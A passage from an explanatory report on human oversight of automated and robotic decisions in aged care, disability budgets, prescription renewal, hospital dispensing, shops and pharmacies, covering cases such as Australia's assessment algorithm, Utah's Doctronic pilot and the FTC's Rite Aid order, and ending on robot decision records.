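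Pressure for a change came from several sources. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an investigation in April. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called human oversight essential. SBS News reported on John Wilson, who died in late April, three weeks before his funding came through. His family had paid for a ramp and a fall monitor themselves. The government also began a rapid review of how the system sets priorities.

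Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. With a Senate vote approaching, the government proposed a narrower change. In July, Rae preferred to let an assessment organisation refer a complex case to the Secretary, the head of the department. The Secretary would have some discretion over the result, but the assessors would still have none.

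According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The first was to explain automated decisions plainly, publish the algorithms and give people a way to seek review. The second was to make an organisation responsible for checking such decisions.

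The Ombudsman's finding concerns power and openness. He did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, and his finding would stand even if the algorithm were usually right. The department answered that the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 later assessments had informed the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

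He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

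A single office at the top could treat unusual cases consistently, but cases could also pile up there. At the rate Rae gave, 260,000 assessments in about six months, referring half a percent would send the Secretary 50 cases a week, and referring 5% would send 500. The existing review process takes 90 days, and Rae said only that he wanted the new one to be quick. A home-care robot needs an answer within minutes or hours, so somebody on duty has to have the power to change its decision, rather than a committee or the manufacturer.

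### Disability budgets under the NDIS

Australia is planning a similar division of power for disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Its planners have traditionally judged which supports are reasonable and necessary for each person. Amendments passed in 2024 allow the agency that runs the scheme to assess a person's support needs and then use a set method to calculate their total budget. The change was originally planned to begin in mid-2026.

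*Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate these budgets and that the agency's delegates would have no discretion to amend them. A delegate who thought a budget was wrong could ask for another assessment. The agency says a person will still make each decision. Both can be true, because a delegate can legally make the decision without being able to choose a different figure.

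Critics fear a repeat of the aged-care dispute. Healthed's opinion piece *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* uses "agency laundering" to mean attributing a morally serious decision to an algorithm so that nobody seems responsible for it. In July 2026, the government was also taking further NDIS legislation through parliament. The World Socialist Web Site's strongly partisan *Australia* (2026) accuses the government of pressing ahead despite opposition in thousands of submissions to a Senate inquiry.

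A fixed method could still help some disabled people, such as those who struggle to argue with a planner or cannot afford expert reports. The risk is greater for people whose needs are badly described in the assessment. A second assessment with the same questions will probably miss those needs again, just as a robot that repeats a question learns little about why someone refused. The delegate therefore needs to be able to depart from the method or add facts that the assessment's questions did not cover.

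### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, the person who receives the software's answer can change it, so the question there is how carefully they check it. Since early 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic test software that handles prescription renewal requests. A patient answers the software's questions, and it either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

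The list of eligible medicines has about 190 entries, all common drugs that people take long term. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah recommended removing several more drugs before the launch, and the final list reflects their advice. This routing rule is very simple because the software can apply it by looking up a drug's name.

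In Phase 1 of the three-phase pilot, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The initial plan was for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine this way, and then check fewer. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

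In the state's data, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated 28%. Doctronic analysed the cases in which the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as none, minor or minor to moderate. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. These early results are encouraging, but the company was rating the risks of its own software, and three months is too short to detect harms that develop slowly. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

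The state also considered that the software can check which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but may not have the patient's blood tests, blood pressure or hospital notes. The Office decided not to require access to full health records, partly because many patients have no regular doctor, and partly because pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions with limited information. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons if they decline.

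The Office's own proposals weaken its argument that the list already leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most. It wants laboratory results on file for people who take chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, or apixaban and two other medicines that affect clotting. It would also remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

For apixaban, the Office proposes a fixed set of questions before each renewal about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician, regardless of the software's confidence, so Mrs Evans's request would go to a physician if she mentioned her hour-long nosebleed. A medicine robot could ask the same questions, and would have the advantage of being present when bleeding starts.

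### What agreement rates cannot show

A high rate of agreement between physicians and software seems to show that the software is good. But it could also mean that the physicians approve almost everything. If they never reject a correct recommendation, the relationship is:

agreement = 1 − (software's error rate × share of errors the physician catches)

Very different systems can therefore produce the same figure:

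| Software's error rate | Errors the physician catches | Agreement | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 99% | 0 |
| 4% | A quarter | 99% | 30 |
| 10% | A tenth | 99% | 90 |

The order in which a reviewer sees things affects how many errors they catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice.

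A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

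These figures show why Utah's physicians should sometimes decide before they see the software's recommendation. The figures do not give an error rate for Utah, because renewing a prescription is a different task from reading a mammogram. If a physician decides first and the software's recommendation matches, the two have reached the same answer separately. Deciding first still cannot reveal errors that come from missing facts. If neither the physician nor the software has the information that a patient's kidneys are failing, both may renew a medicine that she should stop.

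A provider can also measure attention directly by adding made-up cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue. If a nurse catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her approval is more reliable than if she catches five. She should know that the provider does this, and a planted case must never lead the robot to act on a real person.

The share of escalations that physicians judge necessary has a similar limit. A physician who knows that the software escalated a request may look harder for a problem, and so find the escalation justified. More importantly, the measure covers only the 28% of requests that the software escalated, while any missed escalations are among the other 72%. Physicians can find these in Phase 1 because they still see those requests, but this check weakens as soon as the software starts to renew prescriptions alone.

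Even perfect results in the first phase would leave some doubt. If physicians checked 250 renewals in one class of medicines and found no harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 ÷ 250). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 harmful errors. The calculation also assumes the physicians would have caught every error among the 250.

### Hospital cabinets and the emergency exception

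Many hospitals keep medicines on the ward in automated dispensing cabinets, which have locked drawers and a screen. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, usually requires a pharmacist to review each order before a nurse takes out the medicine. The cabinet then shows the nurse the medicines approved for that patient. The rule has exceptions for emergencies in which a delay would harm the patient and for cases where the prescriber is present and in control throughout.

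In an emergency, the nurse can press "override" to search a wider range of medicines. This is called a medication override, and it releases a dose without the usual check. Hospitals limit it with an override list of medicines that nurses may remove this way. A good list includes drugs such as naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose within minutes, and leaves out those that can wait for a pharmacist. Pharmacists later compare each override with the patient's orders and check whether it was urgent. If nurses on one ward keep overriding for an ordinary painkiller, the likely cause is a slow pharmacy or a badly designed screen, and punishing the nurses would not fix either.

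A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows what can happen when overrides become routine. In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was anxious while waiting for a scan, and her doctor ordered the sedative Versed, a brand of midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, could not find it in the cabinet, which listed medicines by generic name. She switched to override, typed "VE" and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

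A pharmacist had approved midazolam, the right medicine, about ten minutes before Vaught opened the drawer. She could have taken it out without an override, but it was listed under a name she did not search for. In 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught admitted her mistake, but said that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. Brett Kelman of Kaiser Health News reported that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. Someone who overrides a cabinet several times a shift has little reason to treat the next warning as unusual. Vaught had complete power to change the cabinet's answer, which the Australian assessors lacked, but the cabinet did little to make her stop and think. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity,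 has since urged hospitals to require at least five letters of a drug's name in a cabinet search, which is enough to distinguish "Versed" from "vecuronium" because they differ at the third letter.

A home robot needs a much narrower exception than a hospital does. For one person, it might cover only a reliever inhaler and an adrenaline pen, which the robot would bring as soon as she asked, while calling for help. Every other departure from the medicine routine could wait for a nurse. Before it unlocks anything, the robot should also show the nurse the medicine's name, what it is for and whose it is, because a person in a hurry is more likely to notice "paralyses the muscles" than an unfamiliar name.

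### How many calls one person can handle

Clinicians already receive many warnings from software and dismiss most of them. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Dismissing an alert is often right, for example when a patient has taken the same two medicines together for years without trouble. But people who see many unhelpful warnings start to miss the useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

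Karen Nanji and colleagues measured how often prescribers dismiss alerts and how often those dismissals are appropriate. In a 2014 study of more than 157,000 outpatient alerts, prescribers dismissed 52.6%, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those dismissals appropriate. In a later hospital study, prescribers dismissed 73.3% of alerts, and about 60% of those dismissals were appropriate.

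| Per 1,000 alerts | Outpatients | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 474 | 267 |
| Dismissed appropriately | 279 | 440 |
| Dismissed inappropriately | 247 | 293 |

Prescribers wrongly dismissed about 25% of all alerts in outpatient care and 29% in hospital. A nurse would probably wrongly dismiss a smaller share of a robot's phone calls, because a call is harder to ignore than a box on a screen and concerns one person with a specific problem, but there is no reason to think she would never dismiss one wrongly.

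Time is the first limit on how many calls from robots a nurse can take. If she can spend two hours of her shift on them and each takes six minutes, she can handle 20. If each robot calls once every two days, she can cover 40 robots, as long as the calls are spread out. But calls will cluster, because most people take their medicines at similar times. If six robots call at eight o'clock and each call needs an answer within half an hour, she will finish only five in time. Providers therefore have to plan for the busiest half-hour as well as for the whole shift.

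Those 20 calls are worth less if most are needless. If the nurse dismisses them at the rates that van der Sijs and colleagues found, she will act on about ten at the lowest rate and only one at the highest. Halving the needless calls can help more people than hiring a second nurse, and costs less.

Attention sets a second limit, which can cancel the benefit of a more cautious robot. In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, fixed categories passed on 80 of the 100 decisions that needed a person, in 98 calls. Letting the language model add its own calls raised this to 92 decisions, but in 198 calls. The larger number is better only if the nurse stays almost as attentive:

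attention with 198 calls ÷ attention with 98 calls > 80 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.87

If the nurse deals properly with 90% of the important calls when she gets 98 calls in all, she must deal properly with at least 78% when she gets 198, or the robot that calls more often will help fewer people. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If the nurse's rate fell by 30%, she would deal properly with 58 of the important decisions, compared with 72 under the fixed categories.

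The exact numbers will differ for robots, so a provider should measure them. It should start with a few robots per nurse and check how many planted errors and real problems she catches as it adds more. It should stop adding robots when her catch rate falls, even if she still has time to answer every call. Ancker and colleagues also found that repeated reminders about the same patient made clinicians less responsive. A robot could therefore put a woman's fifth refusal of a vitamin tablet in a weekly list for her prescriber, and phone only about refusals like Mrs Evans's.

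## Shops and pharmacy counters

The nurse who hears about Mrs Evans's apixaban has until 8:45 to speak to her, but a shop assistant may have less than a minute because the customer is at the counter and others are waiting. Yang (2025) reported in *Robot-run bus shop debuts in Beijing* that the Chinese robotics company Galbot expected each of its nine-square-metre robot shops to serve up to 2,000 customers a day. At that maximum, a customer would arrive every 43 seconds on average around the clock, and almost three more would arrive during a two-minute call to a member of staff.

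There is much less evidence on which decisions robots should pass to staff in shops than in care. In a chapter of *It's not (just) about the robots* (2024), Ley, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio found "hardly any research" on the ethical and social effects of retail robots, and mapped the likely effects on jobs, the environment, wellbeing and privacy. There do not seem to be any shop trials of rules for when a robot should pass a decision to staff, so the best evidence comes from companies' own figures and a legal case about face-recognition software.

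### Five decisions at the counter

The defaults below apply the criteria for care decisions to shops. Nobody has tested them.

| Decision | What the robot may do | What goes to staff | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an age-restricted sale | Ask for proof of age, and sell if it is valid | Missing or doubtful proof; an adult who may be buying for a child | No sale |
| Treating someone as a suspected thief | Report what it saw, such as a packet going into a coat pocket | Whether to approach the person, and everything after that | The person leaves |
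| Choosing whom to serve first | Follow an order that staff have set and customers can see | Disputes, and needs the order does not cover | The robot keeps to the order, except in an emergency |
| Selling to someone who seems confused | Repeat the product and price, and offer help | Whether to advise against the sale or refuse it | Sell goods the customer can return; hold medicines and gift cards |
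| Responding to someone in distress | Ask whether they want help, and call staff | How to help, and whom else to involve | Call emergency services if the person may be in danger |

The last column matters more in a shop than in a home, because staff will often respond too late. The owner has to decide beforehand which mistake is easier to put right. An adult who is refused wine because she cannot prove her age goes without it for one evening. If the robot lets a thief leave, the shop can replace the stolen razor blades, but it cannot undo a false accusation made in front of a customer's neighbours. The robot should therefore never block the exit.

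Age checks need the least judgment because the law already puts a child's safety above the shop's sale. The robot only has to establish the customer's age. Staff handle cases where the age is unclear or isn't enough to decide the sale, such as when a man with valid proof of age may be buying for two teenagers waiting outside.

It is harder to decide what a robot should do when a customer seems confused. Suppose an elderly man talking on his phone in a shop asks a robot for £400 of gift cards. He may be buying presents, or the caller may be a fraudster telling him to buy the cards and read out the codes. The robot could show the same warning to everyone who spends that much on gift cards, and ask staff to speak to him before it hands over the cards. It should not refuse him because he seems old or muddled, since that would take away an ordinary freedom and could be unlawful discrimination.

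If a robot stops to call staff only when it doubts a customer, the other people in the queue will soon learn that a pause means suspicion. It should ask everyone who buys a given product the same question, and use the same neutral words while it waits for staff.

Robots may also replace some of the people who would notice a problem. Ley and her co-authors point out that some customers go shopping partly for human contact. A cashier who chats to the same woman every Tuesday may notice that she has started buying the same things twice, while a robot would need a record of her purchases to do so. Ley and her co-authors also warn that cameras and sensors can have a chilling effect, in which people change their behaviour because something is watching them. In a pharmacy, this could stop someone from asking about an embarrassing symptom.

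### When one customer has to wait

A robot that can attend to only one person at a time has to choose whom to help first. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, March 2026), a workshop paper, starts from the view that reasonable people disagree about who that should be. Some might favour the next person in the queue, others the person with the most urgent need or the most vulnerable person. If the robot's language model chooses silently, it applies one of these principles without anyone's agreement, and it may choose differently when a request is worded differently.

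Ng proposes dividing the decision into three layers:

1. The organisation that runs the robot defines a short menu of acceptable priority modes and excludes discriminatory ones.
2. Authorised staff select one mode for a period, such as a shift. Customers cannot switch it, and staff can do so only a limited number of times.
3. Anyone whom the robot makes wait can challenge that particular decision without reopening the general rule.

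In Ng's example, a guide robot works in a busy passage between a railway station and a shopping mall. Staff have set it to "urgency first" mode. A tourist asks for directions just before a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and promises to help them next. If the tourist objects, through a spoken phrase, a button or an operator, the robot briefly explains and can pass the complaint to staff. It records the mode, the delay, the objection and the outcome.

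Ng acknowledges not having tested any of this, and suggests experiments comparing three versions of a robot: one with a silent default, one that announces its mode, and one that also accepts challenges. Researchers could measure whether people understand the mode, think the process is fair and manage to complain under time pressure. Ng also expects that some people will find it harder than others to complain, and that a visible rule may lead staff to trust the robot too much.

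The proposal is sensible for a shop, but a robot told to put "urgency first" still has to judge whose need is urgent, and a loud customer may seem more urgent than a quiet one with chest pain. Staff could give it a short list of triggers, such as someone who has collapsed, cannot breathe or asks for an inhaler, and have it otherwise serve people in queue order. The rule is better posted on a wall sign than announced by the robot, because announcing "Vulnerable customers first" would reveal to everyone in the pharmacy that the customer at the counter is considered vulnerable.

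A challenge will rarely change the outcome in time. If the tourist waits two minutes, the wait may be over before anyone reads the challenge. Challenges mainly help managers see that the same kind of customer keeps having to wait, which they can correct by changing the menu.

### What Rite Aid told its staff to do

The best-documented case of shop staff acting on automated alerts about customers involved cameras rather than robots. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the company, alleging that it had built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it linked to theft or other wrongdoing. When a customer appeared to match someone on the list, employees got an alert on their phones.

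Most entries on the list carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant employees should approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies deploying facial recognition continue to be watched*, a law firm's summary, adds that employees were to do this if they believed the match was accurate, which formally left the decision to a person.

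According to the FTC, Rite Aid employees had little basis for judging whether the facial recognition software's matches were correct. Many of the pictures were blurred, and their training covered little or nothing about false matches. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy. A later version let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid told them to do so, but the FTC says the company did nothing to make sure they did.

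Some of the errors were obvious to anyone who could see all the alerts together, but employees in a single shop saw only a message that a thief had just walked in. In five days, the software matched one picture more than 900 times in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx added another picture, which produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Those were nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, so there must have been more than 20,000 in total.

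The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and sent some away without their medicine. According to the complaint, CBS News reported, a worker stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations. It told Supermarket News that the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, and that the pilot had ended more than three years earlier.

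Better software would have helped, but false alerts can outnumber true ones even when the error rate is low. Suppose 2,000 people visit a shop in a day and two of them are on its watchlist. If the software recognises both and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 1,998, it produces two true alerts and about ten false ones, so about five in six of the people employees approach would have been misidentified.

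The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and made it delete the pictures and any software derived from them. The order also set conditions for any other system that used people's bodies or behaviour for security, including these:

- The company must test the system before use and every year, under realistic conditions, and check for differences between groups.
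- Operators need yearly training, including on automation bias.
- For each alert, the company must record whether it decided the alert was wrong and what operators did because of it.
- A customer must get written notice of any action that could harm them, before or at the time, unless safety prevents it.
- The company must acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30.
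- It must stop using a system if it cannot promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

Rite Aid went bankrupt for a second time and closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years after the settlement, so nobody has seen how well these safeguards would work there. The FTC's website lists the related court case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation*, as pending.

A shop robot with a camera could repeat the whole sequence and also approach the customer itself. The order's conditions would be a reasonable minimum for such a robot, but they would not replace the simpler rule that the robot describes what it saw in the shop that day and a person who has checked the footage decides whether to speak to the customer.

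### Robots that fill orders

Most pharmacy robots have much less power than that. Galbot's G1, which has two arms and a wheeled base, began work at a pharmacy in Beijing's Haidian district in March 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the robot finds medicines on the shelves, packs them and puts each order in a pickup cabinet. It also counts and restocks the medicines. Staff said it had cut the need for labour by more than half, leaving pharmacists more time to review prescriptions and advise customers.

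Galbot's other shops mostly sell simpler things. The Shanghai government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) describes one whose only employee is a robot that recommends products, takes payment and hands over a cola when asked. Few of those sales involve a value judgment, but if a customer collapsed at the counter, the robot would have no colleague to call.

The figures for the pharmacies come largely from the company. Medservice, a Kazakh website, quotes Galbot managers as saying that the robots run nearly 50 pharmacy warehouses in 24 cities, each able to process up to 1,000 orders a day. The managers put picking accuracy above 95%, while CGTN reports a success rate of about 99.5% for grasping. At 1,000 single-item orders a day, the managers' figure would mean up to 50 failures and CGTN's about five. Neither source explains whether a failure means dropping a box, which would delay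 the order, or picking the wrong medicine, which could harm the customer.

Reports also disagree about how much people still do. *银河通用Galbot持证卖药，人形机器人解锁医药零售场景*, a November 2026 DoNews column, describes a robot filling an order in under three minutes at 2:30 a.m. in a Shanghai pharmacy with no assistant on duty. *Robot lékárník pomůže s přípravou objednávek, finální krok zůstává na člověku*, from the Czech news site Novinky.cz, reports that the final step remains with a person. Both could be right, since a pharmacist elsewhere may have approved the Shanghai order before the robot picked it.

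The column calls the G1 China's first licensed robot medicine seller, but official sources do not support this. Beijing's licensing rules (北京市药监局, *北京市药品零售企业许可管理规定*) apply to retail companies, which the city encourages to offer 24-hour service and use smart devices. CGTN also says that the operating company must hold the permit. The company therefore remains answerable for what the robot hands over. A licence doesn't show how often the robot makes mistakes, and there seems to be no independent trial that has measured this.

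### Who reviews the prescription

A robot can pick the right box for a prescription that is wrong for the patient, so reviewing the prescription beforehand matters more than picking the box. *一张处方背后的远程把关* (人民网, the *People's Daily* website, 2026) describes this review at a chain pharmacy in Yinchuan, in north-west China. A human assistant scans the prescription and uploads it. About a minute later, the system shows that the prescription has passed review and returns a signature confirmed by fingerprint. If the customer has a question, the assistant can start a video call with a reviewer at head office.

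The same arrangement could serve a robot pharmacy at night. A minute may be enough to review a familiar prescription, but a quick approval is not evidence that anyone read it closely. There may also be too few pharmacists to do the reviews. Xinjiang's medicines regulator (新疆药监局), in *《关于优化自治区药品零售企业配备使用执业药师若干措施的通知》政策解读*, lists two main problems, one of which is that licensed pharmacists cannot review prescriptions throughout opening hours. A robot that lets a shop stay open all night makes this shortage worse unless the company also pays for someone to review prescriptions at night.

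Hospitals divide the work in much the same way. At Queen's Hospital in Romford, two robots pick medicines and send them by conveyor belt to the dispensing pharmacist, according to NHS England's *Meet the robots revolutionising London's pharmacies* (2026). 韩 (2026) reports in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！健麾信息加速布局“AI+医疗”* that a humanoid robot at a Shanghai hospital restocks the dispensing machine and is still learning to fill prescriptions and serve patients at the window. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden*, describe a three-armed robot in Beijing that mixes drugs for infusion. Pharmacists still handle unusual doses and judge which drugs are compatible. The manufacturer intends to build a version that proposes its own handling plans, and says a pharmacist would have to approve each one before mixing starts.

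The American company Queue has a machine that fills and verifies prescriptions for 250 common medicines with nobody involved in the dispensing step, according to PYMNTS's *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds* (2026). That could be safe if the verification is good, because matching a tablet to a label is a question of fact. Someone still needs to review the prescription to decide whether the patient should have the tablet at all.

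Software that advises on medicines also needs limits. In 2026, a provincial hospital in north-east China introduced an AI pharmacist, which is software on a phone rather than a robot. It answers routine questions, such as what to do about a missed dose. *省医院 AI数智人药师上线* (周, 2026) lists what it cannot handle reliably, including medicines for children, pregnancy, liver or kidney problems, and marked discomfort after a dose. The hospital directs those patients to a clinic run by pharmacists. The list is a sound routing rule if the software applies it. If patients have to apply it themselves, those who don't know they have kidney problems won't know to go to the clinic.

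### An operator on a screen or an employee in the shop

When a shop robot needs human help, it may come from shop staff nearby or from a remote operator watching through the robot's camera. No studies seem to compare the two in shops, but they clearly have different strengths.

| | Remote operator | Employee in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cover at night | One person can serve many shops | Each shop needs someone |
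| What they notice | What the camera and microphone pick up | The whole scene, including a smell of alcohol or a friend waiting outside |
| What they can do | Talk, move the robot and phone for help | Also give first aid, or take someone to a quiet room |
| Patterns across shops | Can see the same false alert in many places | See only their own shop |

A remote operator, like a nurse, can get calls from several robots at once, and a customer at the counter will not wait long. If the connection fails, the robots in every shop have no one to ask.

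"Remote operator" can also mean either someone who moves the robot's arm when it gets stuck or someone who makes decisions the robot may not make. A technician who can open the medicine cabinet from her desk has no more authority to approve a sale than the robot does, while a remote pharmacist may have that authority without being able to control the robot. The Standard's *Mainland embodied AI firm Galbot opens first autonomous retail stores in HK* reports that three robot shops in Hong Kong work without human teleoperation. A customer can learn from this that the robot moves its own arm, but not who would decide about a disputed sale.

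If a robot in Galbot's warehouses fails to pick up a box, it tries up to three more times, and if it still fails, a support worker comes. That delay is acceptable for a stuck box, but not for a customer who has fainted. A shop with no staff should therefore have an operator who can reach the local emergency services, and should not sell anything that requires someone to assess the customer in person.

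Judging whether someone is stealing is the decision that most needs both a remote reviewer and an employee in the shop. At Rite Aid, a reviewer could have noticed that one face had appeared in 130 shops within a week, and an employee could have seen that a supposed thief was a child.

### A second pack of painkillers

Suppose a pharmacy in England has a robot at the counter and a pharmacist in the back room. A man buys a pack of 32 paracetamol tablets from the robot and asks for another. By law, nobody may sell him more than 100 tablets at once without a prescription. The pharmacy also limits each customer to one pack, but the pharmacist may lift that limit.

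Limits on paracetamol sales exist mainly to prevent overdoses. Britain reduced pack sizes in 1998, and Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that this had cut deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales by 43%. A determined customer can go to another shop, but many people in a crisis don't. Most people who ask for a second pack, however, expect to have flu for a week, and one pack lasts four days at the maximum adult dose of eight tablets a day.

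The robot adds up the tablets. Two packs make 64, which is lawful but above the pharmacy's limit, so the decision goes to the pharmacist. The robot leaves the second pack on the shelf and tells him what it tells everyone, that a pharmacist has to approve a second pack and will be with him in about a minute. It then sends her this message:

> Please come to the counter. A customer who has bought 32 paracetamol tablets (500 mg) would like 32 more, and the robot has not asked him why.

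The robot does not ask why a customer wants a second pack, because customers would soon learn which answer gets them the tablets. The pharmacist can quietly ask a follow-up question. If the customer's wife and son are ill too, she sells him the pack. If he takes more than eight tablets a day for his back, she explains the danger and helps him find something safer. If he seems desperate, she can stay with him and find urgent help, which matters more than whether he gets the second pack.

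If she has not come after two minutes, the robot does not sell the second pack. It tells him when she will be free and lets him leave with the tablets he has paid for. Withholding a reliever inhaler this way would be wrong, because a delay could kill him, but a customer who wants a second pack of paracetamol usually just has a short wait. If he has said that he wants to harm himself, the robot treats it as an emergency and calls for help straight away.

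If the customer asks for two packs of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals can turn into methamphetamine, the robot can refuse without calling the pharmacist. The legal limit in Britain is 720 mg per sale without a prescription, which is one pack of twelve 60 mg tablets, and she has no power to approve a second. The robot can give the reason and offer her advice about his blocked nose. It should handle a request for four packs of paracetamol, or 128 tablets, the same way.

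He could also come back an hour later and buy another pack from the robot. To prevent that, the pharmacy would have to recognise him. American law requires buyers of pseudoephedrine to show identification so that the seller can record the sale. For paracetamol, a camera system that stored faces would create a watchlist of people who buy painkillers, with the same risk of false matches as Rite Aid's. The pharmacy would do better to accept some repeat purchases and have the pharmacist spend part of the evening at the counter.

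## Records, audits and legal duties

The pharmacist knows when the robot calls her to see a customer, but not when it should have called her and didn't. To find those missed cases, someone has to check the decisions the robot made alone, which requires good records.

### What to record about one refused dose

An auditor reconstructing a decision needs to know what the robot detected, what it tried to do and what the person it asked could see. The table continues the invented case of Mrs Evans, who refused her apixaban after a nosebleed.

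| What to record | Entry for Mrs Evans | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | A recording of both her answers, the software's transcript, and the lock sensor's reading | Whether the software understood her |
| Rule version | Refusal of a critical medicine, version 7, in force since 2 November | Whether the robot used the current rule |
| Action proposed | At 8:16 pm, the planner proposed a third offer | What the robot would have done without a check |
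| Action blocked | The gate stopped the offer, because she had agreed to two at most | Whether the gate works |
| Person asked, and when | The duty nurse: message sent at 8:17, opened at 8:21 | Whether the call went to the right person in time |
| What that person saw | The full message, including her remark about the nosebleed | Whether the nurse had the facts |
| Decision and reasons | At 8:26, Mrs Evans told the nurse she would skip the dose because of the bleeding; the nurse rang the on-call doctor | Who decided what, and why |

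The rule version should also identify the language model and its standing instructions, because a change to either can alter when the robot defers to people.

Keeping a copy of what the nurse saw protects her as well as Mrs Evans. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they could not fully control. If the robot had sent only "refused medication", the record would show that the nurse had no chance to ask about the bleeding.

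### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The box stores time-stamped data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision software. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

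The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, as are those for sound, camera images and the robot's replies. A box could therefore comply with the draft while storing little about any decision except the time. The draft also has no dedicated field for whom the robot asked or what they answered. Manufacturers could record this in the draft's free fields, but each would probably do so differently, and auditors would lose much of the benefit of a common standard.

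Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the contents. The checksum helps detect accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can also replace its checksum, so a care provider that could be at fault should not hold the only copy of the record.

A black box may also miss the most important event. In a fictional accident that Winfield and colleagues use to illustrate an investigation, an older woman called Rose slips while reaching for a kitchen cupboard. Her robot should call for help after a fall, but it keeps losing its connection to the sensors around her home, and disinfectant has damaged the sensors on the robot itself. The robot never detects the fall, so the box has no record of it. The investigators learn about it from Rose, a neighbour and a paramedic.

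The box does help the investigators explain why the robot failed. Its last 24 hours of data show that the robot lost its connection and asked Rose aloud for help several times, but she probably did not understand the problem. The investigators then ask, for each cause, whether the accident would have happened without it. They find that better hearing and undamaged sensors would not have been enough, because the alarm also depended on the lost connection. They recommend a backup connection, and alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose.

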